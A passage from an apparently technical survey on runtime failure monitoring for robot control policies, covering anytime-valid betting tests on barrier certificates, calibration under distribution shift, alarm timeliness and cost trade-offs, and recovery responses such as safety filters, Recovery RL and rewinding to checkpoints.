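Another kind of monitor can check at every step without dividing α, and needs no calibration runs to set its threshold. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) aims to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however long the monitor runs. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the same kind of test to detect when a vision system has lost the object it was following.

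The test works like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against a claim. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the example of betting that a robot will end up closer to an obstacle than its model predicted. Suppose the claim is that this happens at most half the time, and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 if it happens and by 0.5 if it doesn't. If the claim is true, the money can't grow on average. If the robot ends up closer than predicted eight times in a row, the gambler has €25.63, and the claim looks doubtful.

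Ville's inequality guarantees that if an amount starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler starts with €1 and stops on reaching €20. The average amount at the end is still at most €1, so the chance of reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use such a test on learned barrier functions, whose values along a run certify the robot's safety. In their convention, low values are safe. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and must not rise on average. If B meets all these conditions, a robot that starts where B = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of never reaching an unsafe state. However, a learned B may break the last condition in some states, or the robot's motion may have changed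 since training. The monitor therefore tests the null hypothesis that the condition still holds:

E[B(xₜ₊₁), given everything observed up to step t] ≤ B(xₜ)

Let δₜ₊₁ = B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ) be the latest change in B, and let λₜ ≥ 0 be the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before it observes that change. The running product starts at M₀ = 1 and follows

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 + λₜδₜ₊₁).

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Under the null hypothesis, the factor 1 + λδ is at most 1 on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to α, provided the factor is never negative.

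Suppose α is 5%, so the threshold is 20, and λ is always 10. Suppose also that B can't fall by more than 0.1 in one step, which keeps the factor from becoming negative. If B rises by 0.01 at every step, the factor is 1.1. M is 19.2 after 31 steps and 21.1 after 32, so the monitor raises the alarm at step 32. If B instead alternately rises and falls by 0.01, each pair of steps multiplies M by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the evidence doesn't build up.

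Cao and colleagues use only the fact that B can't drop below zero, without assuming a limit on how fast it can fall. This is enough if λ never exceeds 1/B. Their monitor bets more when recent changes in B have been consistently upward and nothing when they have been downward overall. If B starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.01 per step, this rule triggers the alarm after 58 steps, when B is 0.6, which is 40 steps before B would reach the unsafe value of 1.

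In tests on small simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting points and α = 5%, the monitor's alarm rate was at most 0.9% for any starting point when the barrier functions were valid. When they were invalid, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting points in one system and 79% in another. For a simpler monitor that compares B with its starting value, the corresponding figures were only 18% and 24%.

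### Stopping the robot at the alarm

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a VLA, which performed three simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Leaving a box-shaped workspace counted as a violation. They introduced six faults, which either turned the policy's commands in the wrong direction or pushed the arm with a constant force. When the alarm went off, a protective stop set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

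With α = 10%, the standard threshold is 10. Cao and colleagues also tried a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10, which allows earlier alarms but raises the limit on false alarms to about 27%, and one that starts at about 550 and falls to 10. These are the results for the 180 runs with faults:

| Threshold | Limit on false alarms | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the workspace | Tasks completed |
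|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protective stop | – | – | 83 (46.1%) | 12 (6.7%) |
| Low at first | 27% | 137 | 19 (10.6%) | 10 (5.6%) |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 (22.2%) | 10 (5.6%) |
| High at first | 10% | 63 | 65 (36.1%) | 12 (6.7%) |

The protective stop prevented most violations, but it worked best at the threshold with the weakest guarantee. At the threshold with the full 10% guarantee, about twice as many runs left the workspace. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

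Most of the remaining violations happened too fast for the monitor to prevent. In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm. Stopping the arm also didn't help it complete the task, so Cao and colleagues used recorded runs to fit a correction to the policy's commands. With the corrected commands, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once.

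Cao and colleagues stress that the test detects a failing certificate and doesn't forecast entry into the unsafe region. A robot can move towards danger without triggering an alarm as long as the barrier function B still satisfies its condition. The monitor can also raise an alarm when no violation is coming. When a force of 10 N pushed the arm, none of the 30 runs left the workspace, but the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of them. Across all faults, it raised an alarm in at least 54 of the 97 runs that would have stayed inside. These are false alarms if the goal is to predict violations, but they may correctly show that the barrier function no longer fits the robot. The 10% limit covers only runs in which the barrier function is still valid.

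### When deployment differs from calibration

A conformal guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), thresholds for VLA failure detectors generally come from conditions before any shift. If a hospital repaints its corridors, a monitor that measures unfamiliarity may raise an alarm on every delivery, as several monitors did when Xu and colleagues changed the towels. A network that learned to predict people's movements in quiet corridors may underestimate the risk when the hospital becomes busier, causing the monitor to miss more violations than α allows.

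Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, restore the guarantee for shifts of limited size. One way to measure the size is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference that the shift makes to the probability of any event. If 3% of deliveries become completely different and the rest stay the same, ε is at most 3%. The false-alarm rate can then rise by at most three percentage points, so engineers who want to stay below 5% can calibrate for 2%. In general,

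p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉.

The minimum number of calibration runs rises from 19 to 49 in this example. If ε is 5% or more, no finite threshold can guarantee a rate of 5%. The guarantee also requires knowing a limit on ε in advance, which is harder because a hospital can't easily predict how different next year's deliveries will be.

The betting test copes better with a shift because its threshold doesn't come from calibration runs. Its limit on false alarms holds in any environment where B still meets its condition, and if the shift breaks the condition, an alarm is correct. But if B never met the condition, the limit doesn't apply even without a shift. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found a similar problem with streams of forecasts outside robotics. On the real data, one family of these detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends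 counting alarms on clean data before relying on the guarantee, and separately testing the effects of the response to an alarm, because the response caused the damage in that study.

### When interventions change the data

Interventions don't affect the guarantee for the first alarm in an episode, because until then the policy has been in control, as it was during calibration. This reasoning doesn't apply to later alarms. Suppose the delivery robot waits behind a cart for 20 seconds and then drives on. If its threshold varies with time, the monitor compares the robot's scores with those of calibration runs that were 20 seconds further along the route. Forecasting has a similar problem if the network was trained only on runs without interventions, because its forecasts don't account for the possibility that the robot will brake.

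A valid barrier function meets its condition in every state, regardless of how the robot reached it. The monitor can therefore set λ to zero while the backup controller is running, which leaves M unchanged, and resume betting when the policy resumes control. Resetting M to 1 instead would add a new chance of a false alarm at each restart.

Cao and colleagues reset M at the start of each episode, so their limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately. If each of 100 independent deliveries has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the episodes if the limit has to cover all of them. For 100 deliveries, this raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000, and the worked example with λ = 10 then takes 80 steps instead of 32 to raise an alarm.

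Interventions cause the most trouble when engineers recalibrate from the robot's logs. Suppose a hospital updates its alarm threshold every month using only deliveries without an alarm, since those are the ones it knows went well. The first threshold flags 5% of normal deliveries, and the hospital leaves them out of the next calibration. The second threshold flags those plus the top 5% of the rest, for a total of 9.75% of normal deliveries. By the tenth calibration, the monitor would raise a false alarm in 40% of normal deliveries. To prevent this, the hospital needs some calibration runs in which alarms have no effect on the robot, for instance while a staff member who can stop it by hand walks alongside.

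## When an alarm comes early enough to be worth acting on

A correct collision prediction helps only if the robot has enough time left to avoid the collision. Even if its warnings come in time, a monitor is worth using only if its correct alarms prevent more harm than its false alarms cause. Detection and false-alarm rates alone aren't enough to judge either condition, because both also depend on what the robot does after the alarm.

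### What the warning has to leave time for

Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 2 m/s towards the cart. The monitor takes up to 0.3 seconds to raise an alarm after the first sign of trouble, including the wait for its next check, the computation and a second check to confirm. The meta-reasoner takes another 0.2 seconds to choose a response.

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.3 s | 0.6 m |
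| Decision | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| Brakes engage | 0.5 s | 1.0 m |
| Braking | 1.0 s | 1.0 m |

The first sign therefore has to appear when the cart is at least 3 m away, and the alarm has to come by the time it is 2.4 m away, a lead time of 1.2 seconds. An average warning of 23 ms, one of the two figures published for TAIL-Safe, would be too short for the meta-reasoner to choose anything.

Forecasting further ahead can give the robot more time to react, but longer forecasts are usually less certain. If carts sometimes roll across the corridor, a monitor that raises its alarm four seconds before a predicted collision will stop the robot for many carts that would have rolled clear. Waiting until a collision is certain may leave no time to brake.

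*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how delay affects a VLA that controls a simulated household robot. The VLA plans five seconds of movement (50 actions) at a time and receives no new images while the robot carries them out. If a cup slips from the gripper in the first second, the robot may spend the next four moving an empty gripper. CheckVLA uses a world model to predict how the scene should change if the planned actions work, and raises an alarm when the camera images keep differing from that prediction. The same VLA then rewrites the rest of the plan.

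The monitor takes at most 16 ms in 95% of its checks, but a new plan typically takes 286 ms. The system therefore reserves three control steps of 100 ms each, during which the robot continues with the old plan. To see how much this delay matters, the researchers disturbed 1,080 runs by pushing objects, shifting joints or moving things the robot needed, and varied the delay between the alarm and the new plan:

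| Delay | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| 0.1 s | 53.2% |
| 0.3 s | 47.6% |
| 0.5 s | 42.0% |
| 1.0 s | 31.4% |

A robot that ignored the alarm and waited for its next regular replanning completed 34.0% of the tasks. With a delay of one second, acting on the alarm was slightly worse than ignoring it.

### Finding the last useful moment

To judge whether an alarm came in time, researchers have to know the last moment at which a response would have worked. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) found this moment by experiment for a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. If the arm changes direction too sharply, the object slides off. They let the object fall once, then replayed the same movement with an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. Each replay halves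 the remaining interval, so six replays are enough to search 64 time steps.

They did this for simulated runs and also on a real arm, where somebody had to put the object back each time. The dataset has 5,775 simulated runs and 254 real ones, including runs in which nothing fell. An alarm after the last useful moment counts as a false positive, even though the object really does fall. For alarms in time, the researchers compute a timeliness ratio:

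η = time of the alarm / last useful moment

Both times run from the start of the movement. The best η is 1, because an earlier alarm interrupts the work sooner than necessary. On the real arm, one version of PREFAIL reached a precision of 94%, a recall of 98.5% and an average η of 0.93. The ten tested versions of FAIL-Detect, which checks for unfamiliar observations, flagged every run, on average before a third of the available time had passed.

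An η of 1 leaves no slack. If the last useful moment came 0.7 seconds into a movement, an η of 0.93 would leave about 0.05 seconds, enough for an automatic emergency stop but not for a meta-reasoner that needs 0.2 seconds. The search assumes that if a stop works at one moment, it works at every earlier one. That assumption could fail if the stop throws the object off, for instance during a sharp turn early in the movement.

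An alarm that comes early enough for one response may not be early enough for another. Shangguan and colleagues used PREFAIL to keep objects from falling by slowing the arm gradually as the predicted risk rose, instead of stopping it. In their example, the movement was planned to take 1.2 seconds, and the object would have fallen at 0.86 seconds. With the monitor, the arm finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

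Liu, Sun and colleagues define the last useful moment by the repairs they tried. An alarm is timely if it comes after the disturbance has begun and the new plan can start while at least one of the tested repairs still works:

start of disturbance ≤ alarm, and alarm + replanning delay < last recoverable moment

By this definition, CheckVLA caught 77.9% of the failures in time and raised a false alarm in 4.8% of undisturbed successful runs. The new plan typically started 1.3 seconds before the last recoverable moment. A version that predicted the next images without the planned actions as input caught only 48.6% of the failures in time.

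The robot did not always recover after a timely alarm. A single repair after the first alarm rescued 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, but caused failures in 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. One of the tested repairs may still have been possible in the other failed runs, but the VLA didn't necessarily find it. In a sample of 140 failures that remained with the full system, people attributed 31.4% to missed or late alarms, 23.6% to states that were physically unrecoverable before the new plan could start, and 14.3% to wrong actions by the policy that a correct alarm could not have fixed.

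The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if the policy's internal features look unusual or its successive plans disagree, and it adds only 1 to 3 ms to the policy's computing time. The paper scores each failed run by the fraction of the episode that has passed at the first alarm, without marking the last moment when an alarm would still be useful. A missed failure scores 1. If alarms come at 0.2 and 0.4 in two failed runs and a third failure is missed, the average is 0.53. The full metric, AUCPDT, combines this average with precision over all possible thresholds, and lower is better.

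Seligmann and colleagues did not mark the point of failure, because doing so takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a policy can retry. As a result, the score can't show whether an alarm came early enough to be useful. An alarm 30 seconds into a 60-second run scores 0.5 whether the robot dropped a glass at 20 seconds, which makes the alarm too late, or would have dropped it at 40, which leaves enough time for most responses. At a given precision, the earliest possible alarm also scores best on this metric, while the latest alarm that still works scores best on PREFAIL's η.

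### RESCUE and the recoverability horizon

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, asked how the last useful moment changes with the response. They used a simulator, where they could return to the same moment as often as they liked and try something different each time:

1. A policy attempts a task, and the simulator saves the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy every eight or ten steps.
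2. The researchers restore a saved state and let the policy continue, with slight random changes to the arm's movements. They repeat this several times and count how often it completes the task in the time left.
3. They restore the same state again, but first make the arm carry out a fixed recovery script. The arm freezes, then pulls back and settles. Depending on the last gripper command, it may also lower and release the object before pulling back. The policy then resumes.
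4. They do the same for other saved states along the run.

Each restart is called a branch. If Q(s, a) is the chance of completing the task from state s with response a, the best available chance is

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

The recoverability horizon is the last saved state at which V(s) is at least τ, which the researchers mainly set to 0.5. If no saved state reaches τ, the run has no horizon. In one failed run, the horizon was at step 48 when the policy simply continued.

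The researchers started with four branches per response at each state and increased this to 16 where the result was close. They used a cautious estimate of Q instead of the raw success rate, so a state needs three successes out of four, or ten out of 16, to reach 0.5. They also checked that restoring a state reproduced the original experiment, and the arm's recorded motion matched exactly in all 3,000 test replays.

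The experiments used two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Most runs came from LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with added disturbances such as sensor noise. In two other settings, the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions. In total, they recorded 1,562 ordinary runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 branches. This table shows how many failures had at least one state that qualified:

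| Setting | Failures | By continuing | With the recovery script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weaker noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first setting, one response or the other could recover 34 of the 66 failures. Where both worked, the script usually moved the horizon later, by a median of 40 steps. The script didn't change the number of recoverable failures for π0.5, and it made things worse in both settings with added noise. This may be partly because it uses up 20 to 30 of the 220 steps in an episode and can make the arm let go of an object it was holding correctly.

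The horizon often came before anything had visibly gone wrong. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median horizon was step 44 when the policy continued. In runs where the robot later dropped the object, the horizon typically came 34 steps before the drop.

Recoverability doesn't always decline steadily. In eight of 20 failures studied more closely, the script's chance of success clearly fell and then rose again. A robot may be harder to help halfway through a grasp than afterwards. The horizon is therefore the latest moment that qualifies, and an earlier alarm doesn't guarantee that the response will work when the alarm sounds.

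When the policy simply continued, every monitor tested raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures where the two times could be compared. But with OpenVLA-OFT, the horizon came so early that alarms raised at random times were also late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

The four definitions of "in time" differ in the response they assume:

| Source | An alarm is in time if | Response tested |
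|---|---|---|
| Shangguan and colleagues | an emergency stop would still prevent the fall | Emergency stop |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | a new plan can start while a tested repair still works | Rewriting the rest of the plan |
| Seligmann and colleagues | no cut-off, but earlier alarms score better | None |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | it comes no later than the recoverability horizon | Continuing, or a fixed recovery script |

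### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm that comes in time may still not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues analyzed this for the simplest response, which is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. They measure all penalties in resets, so one reset has a penalty of 1. They also penalize time, at a rate that gives a successful run of typical length a penalty of 0.1.

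A correct alarm saves only time here. The failed attempt would have ended in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves the steps between the alarm and the time limit. A false alarm costs a reset and a whole new attempt, minus the steps that the interrupted run would still have needed. These are the inputs for a monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while:

| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
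|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 0.1372 | 0.1143 |
| d | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| t_d | Average step of a correct alarm | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| T_s | Natural length of the successful runs with a false alarm | 116.00 | 128.87 |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| c | Cost per step, in resets | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
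| C_never | Cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |

Let f be the false-alarm rate. The monitor breaks even when its savings on failed attempts equal its costs on successful ones:

p d c (T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) f [1 + C_never − c (T_s − t_fa)]

The new attempt after a false alarm costs C_never because, at break-even, completing a task costs the same with the monitor as without it. Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

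f* = p/(1 − p) × d c (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C_never − c (T_s − t_fa)]

For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves 87 steps, worth 0.0897 resets. A false alarm costs 1 + 0.2972 − 0.0558 = 1.2414 resets. So

f* = 0.1590 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.2414 = 1.01%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would stop about 121 of the 137 failures early, saving 10.8 resets. It would also interrupt about 63 of the 863 successful attempts, adding 77.7 resets. The net loss is about 67 resets over the roughly 800 attempts that still succeed, or 0.0835 resets per completed task, which matches the figure the researchers found by adding up the episodes directly. This raises the effort per completed task by 28%. For π0.5, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, but the actual rate was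 7.04%.

A better detector wouldn't help much. Even one that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using with OpenVLA-OFT only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 3%. A correct alarm saves at most 220 steps, or 0.23 resets, and a false alarm wastes more than five times as much.

### Monitors that didn't pay for themselves

None of the monitors was shown to reduce the number of resets per completed task in the two main settings, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. A monitor that flagged jerky actions added 0.056 resets per completed task with OpenVLA-OFT and 0.070 with π0.5. One that measured disagreement between π0.5's sampled actions added 0.024, even though its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%.

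The largest loss, about 0.5 resets per task, came from a monitor modelled on SAFE, which uses the policy's internal features. The monitor was good at ranking failed runs above successful ones, but a threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 26.5% on tasks held out from training.

Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13. In a separate test, the researchers chose thresholds to minimise losses instead of aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. Five of the eight combinations of monitor and response then raised no alarms on new runs. Only the stalled-gripper monitor with the recovery script had an estimated saving, which was 0.006 resets per task, with a 95% interval from a saving of 0.020 to a loss of 0.014.

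These monitors would have looked good in most published comparisons. AUCPDT favoured the monitor in all 15 combinations of monitor and test set, but no monitor beat never intervening on cost. Run length partly explains this, as it does in one of SAFE's simulators, because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps.

Monitors did better where failures were common. In the settings with added noise, the SAFE-style monitor produced a net saving in three of six evaluations. The largest was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed. The ratio of failures to successes, p/(1 − p), explains much of this. It rises from 0.16 when 13.7% of attempts fail to 0.52 when 34% do, so the same time saved on each failure offsets more false alarms.

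The results depend on the researchers' own assumptions about how to weigh time against resets. They varied the weight on time tenfold, counting the time a typical successful run takes as equal to anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the stall monitor still produced a net loss with OpenVLA-OFT. Their model also treats each retry as a fresh attempt drawn from the same mix of tasks, but a delivery robot that goes back to its starting point may find the same cart in the same place.

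### When a failure does harm

All 262 failures in RESCUE were simulated attempts that ran out of time. None caused injury or damage, so an alarm could save a few seconds at most. The results are good evidence against stopping a capable policy whenever it seems likely to miss its deadline, but they provide little evidence about collisions.

To include harm, let q be the chance of a violation given the alarm, r the share of violations that the intervention averts, H the harm of a violation and C the cost of intervening. Without an intervention, the expected harm is qH. With one, it is q(1 − r)H, plus the cost C. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when

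q · r · H > C.

Suppose, using invented values, that a collision does as much harm as 100 resets, that stopping averts half of the collisions, and that a stop does as much harm as 1.2 resets, close to the figure for a false alarm in RESCUE. Stopping is then worthwhile if q, the share of alarms that are true, exceeds 1.2/(0.5 × 100) = 2.4%, so the robot should stop even if 97 out of 100 alarms are false.

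The rule doesn't justify acting on every alarm. In the earlier example, with one collision per 1,000 deliveries and a false-alarm rate of 5%, q was only 1.9%, just below the required 2.4%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 3.9% to reach that threshold. That is almost four times the stall monitor's limit of 1.01%, even though failures in RESCUE were 137 times as common as collisions are here.

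The minimum q also depends heavily on the response. If slowing down had a C of 0.1 resets and averted a fifth of the collisions, a q of 0.5% would be enough. If stopping can itself cause harm, C goes up. Suppose one stop in 100 makes somebody run into the robot from behind, and this does a tenth of the harm of a collision with the cart. This adds an average of 0.1 resets per stop to C and raises the minimum q to 2.6%.

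Waiting usually raises q, because harmless situations sort themselves out, but it eventually lowers r. Suppose the delivery robot approaches 1,000 carts that look dangerous from three seconds away, and 15 of these approaches would end in a collision, ten on dry floors and five on wet ones. It needs one second's warning to stop in time on a dry floor and 1.5 seconds on a wet one. Leaving out the time for the decision, and again with invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

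| Stop at this time before impact | Approaches that still look dangerous | q | Collisions avoided | Harm averted minus cost of stopping, in resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1,000 | 1.5% | 15 | 1,500 − 1,200 = 300 |
| 1.5 s | 150 | 10% | 15 | 1,500 − 180 = 1,320 |
| 1 s | 50 | 30% | 10 | 1,000 − 60 = 940 |
| 0.5 s | 20 | 75% | 0 | 0 − 24 = −24 |

The forecast is most accurate half a second before impact, but that is too late to prevent the collision because the brakes engage only as the robot hits the cart. The best time to trigger the brakes is 1.5 seconds before impact, the last moment when braking works on both floors.

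The quantity r is the hardest of these to measure, because a hospital can't let its robots hit people to learn how many collisions braking would have prevented. RESCUE's method could provide an estimate. Researchers would restore a simulated robot to a state shortly before an impact, let it brake in some branches and drive on in others, and count the collisions. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the simulator models friction, brakes and pedestrians.

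## Responses to an alarm and the return of control

Some responses to an alarm only keep the robot safe, while others also try to save the task. For the delivery robot and the cart, the main options are:

| Response | What the delivery robot does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Brakes to a standstill | Room to stop, and a place where standing still is safe |
| Backup controller | Steers past slowly under simple rules | A controller that works from the state in which it takes over |
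| Smallest correction | Slows just enough | A test of which commands are safe |
| Learned recovery policy | Swerves as it learned to in training | Examples of danger to learn from |
| Return to an earlier state | Reverses to the last junction | A clear way back |
| New plan | Takes another corridor | Time to plan, and a planner that can cope from here |
| Stronger policy | Lets a larger network drive | A second policy that does better in this situation |
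| Call to a person | Asks a porter to move the cart | A safe state to wait in |

A robot can combine these responses. With about a second left, the delivery robot can't wait for a porter, so it would brake first and then call for help. The right response also depends on the fault. *ForkCast* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that may need a different camera view if something hides its target, but a corrected movement if the target has shifted.

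### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is usually the safest response for a slow robot on a flat floor. It can be dangerous for a two-legged robot climbing stairs, which may fall if it freezes mid-stride, so it has to put its foot down first. An aeroplane can't stop in flight because it needs airspeed to stay up. A robot arm that releases its grip when it stops will drop what it is holding. Even the delivery robot shouldn't stop in a fire doorway or between the doors of a lift.

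Cutting power to the motors stops a robot even if its controller has crashed, but an arm without mechanical brakes will then sink under its own weight. A controlled stop keeps the motors powered while they slow the arm and hold it up, so it depends on the controller and motors still working. Designers therefore have to choose a safe end state for each part of a task. For example, if the delivery robot is in a lift doorway and the space ahead is clear, it might drive another metre before stopping.

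### The smallest safe correction

A safety filter leaves the policy in charge and changes its command as little as possible. Let u_des be the policy's command and B a barrier function that is positive inside the safe set. The filter sends the motors

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to B′(x, u) + B(x) ≥ 0.

For the delivery robot without its brake delay, B = d − v²/4. B changes at the rate B′ = −v − vu/2, where u is the robot's acceleration. At 2 m/s and 2.5 m from the cart, B is 1.5 and B′ is −2 − u, so the condition becomes u ≤ −0.5, which is the gentle braking of 0.5 m/s² mentioned earlier. If the policy proposes to brake at 1 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At the same speed but only 1 m from the cart, the filter has to brake at 2 m/s², the brakes' maximum. If the robot is any closer at that speed, no available command meets the condition, and the robot needs some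 other response.

If a robot can both brake and steer, its designers must decide how large a change in steering counts as equal to a given change in braking. A poor choice could make the robot swerve when gentle braking would have been enough.

The filter also can't get the robot past the cart. If the policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the filter lets the robot creep towards the cart more and more slowly, and the delivery never arrives. TAIL-Safe similarly corrects an arm's actions with small changes, but it relies on a learned critic, so it offers no guarantee.

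### Recovery RL

Where nobody can write down a barrier function, a robot can learn how to get out of danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy for the task and another for recovery. The task policy pursues only the reward. The recovery policy picks actions that lower the risk Q estimated by a safety critic. If ε is the highest acceptable risk, the robot's action is

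a = a_task if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and a_rec otherwise.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings of violations that the researchers caused on purpose, for instance by steering the robot at the nearest obstacle. The task policy then learns by trial and error, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the risk is too high. After a takeover, the training data pair the outcome with the action the task policy proposed, not the recovery action the robot carried out, so that the task policy learns what its dangerous proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

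Recovery RL outperformed five earlier methods, each of which trained a single policy for both reward and safety. In six simulated tasks, which included navigating a maze and pulling out a block without toppling its neighbours, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles, it did three times as well, though with only three runs per method.

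In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had flagged the danger, but the recovery policy didn't prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead call a person when recovery is hard to learn. This would work only if the person could act in time.

### What makes a backup trustworthy

A backup controller can be less skilled than the policy, but it has to work from the states in which it takes over. In these states the robot is already moving too fast, too close to something or off balance, so thousands of uneventful hours of driving are poor evidence that the backup will work.

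In Recovery RL, the alarm and the recovery policy use the same critic, so an error in the critic can affect both. In the block tasks, a recovery method that planned ahead with a learned dynamics model did much better than one that only followed the critic. The researchers suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

A backup that must diagnose a problem before responding may have no response to a new one. *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains a separate recovery policy for each kind of failure found in simulation, and lets the original policy continue if a vision-language model doesn't recognise the failure. Continuing may be reasonable after a failed grasp, but when the alarm warns of a collision, it could let the collision happen. The robot therefore needs a default response that doesn't require a diagnosis.

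The backup must also be fast enough. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, built a safety controller that searches for an escape instead of following a fixed manoeuvre. Let φ be a function that is positive in unsafe states. Given the policy's command u₀, the controller tries to

find u₁, …, u_(T−1) such that φ(x_t) ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T.

If such a sequence exists, the policy's command passes. If not, the controller searches again without requiring u₀, and carries out the first command of any safe sequence it finds. If there is none, the model predicts that a violation is unavoidable within T steps. This interferes less often than a fixed manoeuvre would, because a command passes if any safe sequence can follow it. However, the sequence only has to be safe for T steps, so the robot may end up somewhere it can't remain safe. The search would also be too slow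 for a real car, which can't pause to wait for it as a simulator can. In a driving simulator, it took 0.39 seconds on average, although the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds.

### Going back to a familiar state

Most recent recovery methods for large policies try to complete the task after an error such as a missed grasp, and their experiments measure task completion rather than safety violations. These methods usually leave the policy unchanged.

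Policies make more mistakes in unfamiliar states, so one approach is to return the robot to a familiar one. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan et al., 2026) does this for robots that learned from demonstrations. Before deployment, a vision-language model marks good places to restart in the demonstrations, such as just after a grasp. The system tracks which of these checkpoints the robot has passed as it works, and raises an alarm when the policy's latest plan differs too much from its previous one. The robot then moves straight back to its most recent checkpoint, deletes the old plan and tries again.

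On a real two-armed robot, Rewind-IL raised the average success rate from 66.7% to 80.0% across six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer, with 20 runs of each task per condition. In a harder test, a person disturbed every run until part of the task had visibly failed, for example by reopening a drawer that the robot had closed. The policy succeeded in 18.3% of these runs on its own and in 76.7% with Rewind-IL.

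Where the robot backed up to mattered more than which detector raised the alarm. When the robot backed up only until the alarm cleared, success in the disturbed runs fell to 20.8%, because it stopped on the same path that had led to the failure. Success was still 67.5% when FAIL-Detect raised the alarm and the robot returned to a checkpoint.

Rewind-IL returns the arms to an earlier position, but it can't undo damage to objects, such as a broken cup. It also assumes that the way back is clear. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues suggest retracing the robot's recent path or using a motion planner in cluttered places. Even if the delivery robot retraces its path, someone may now be standing where it was clear ten seconds ago.

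### Giving the policy a familiar goal

B2FF, the method in *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), leaves the robot where it is and changes its goal. It works with VLAs that first generate an image of how the scene should look a little later, then choose actions to reach it. After a slip, the VLA would normally generate this image from an unfamiliar scene and may get it wrong. B2FF therefore has the VLA generate a series of 12 images before the robot starts moving. When something goes wrong, a small network picks one of up to five of them from around the current stage of the task, and the VLA uses it as the goal.

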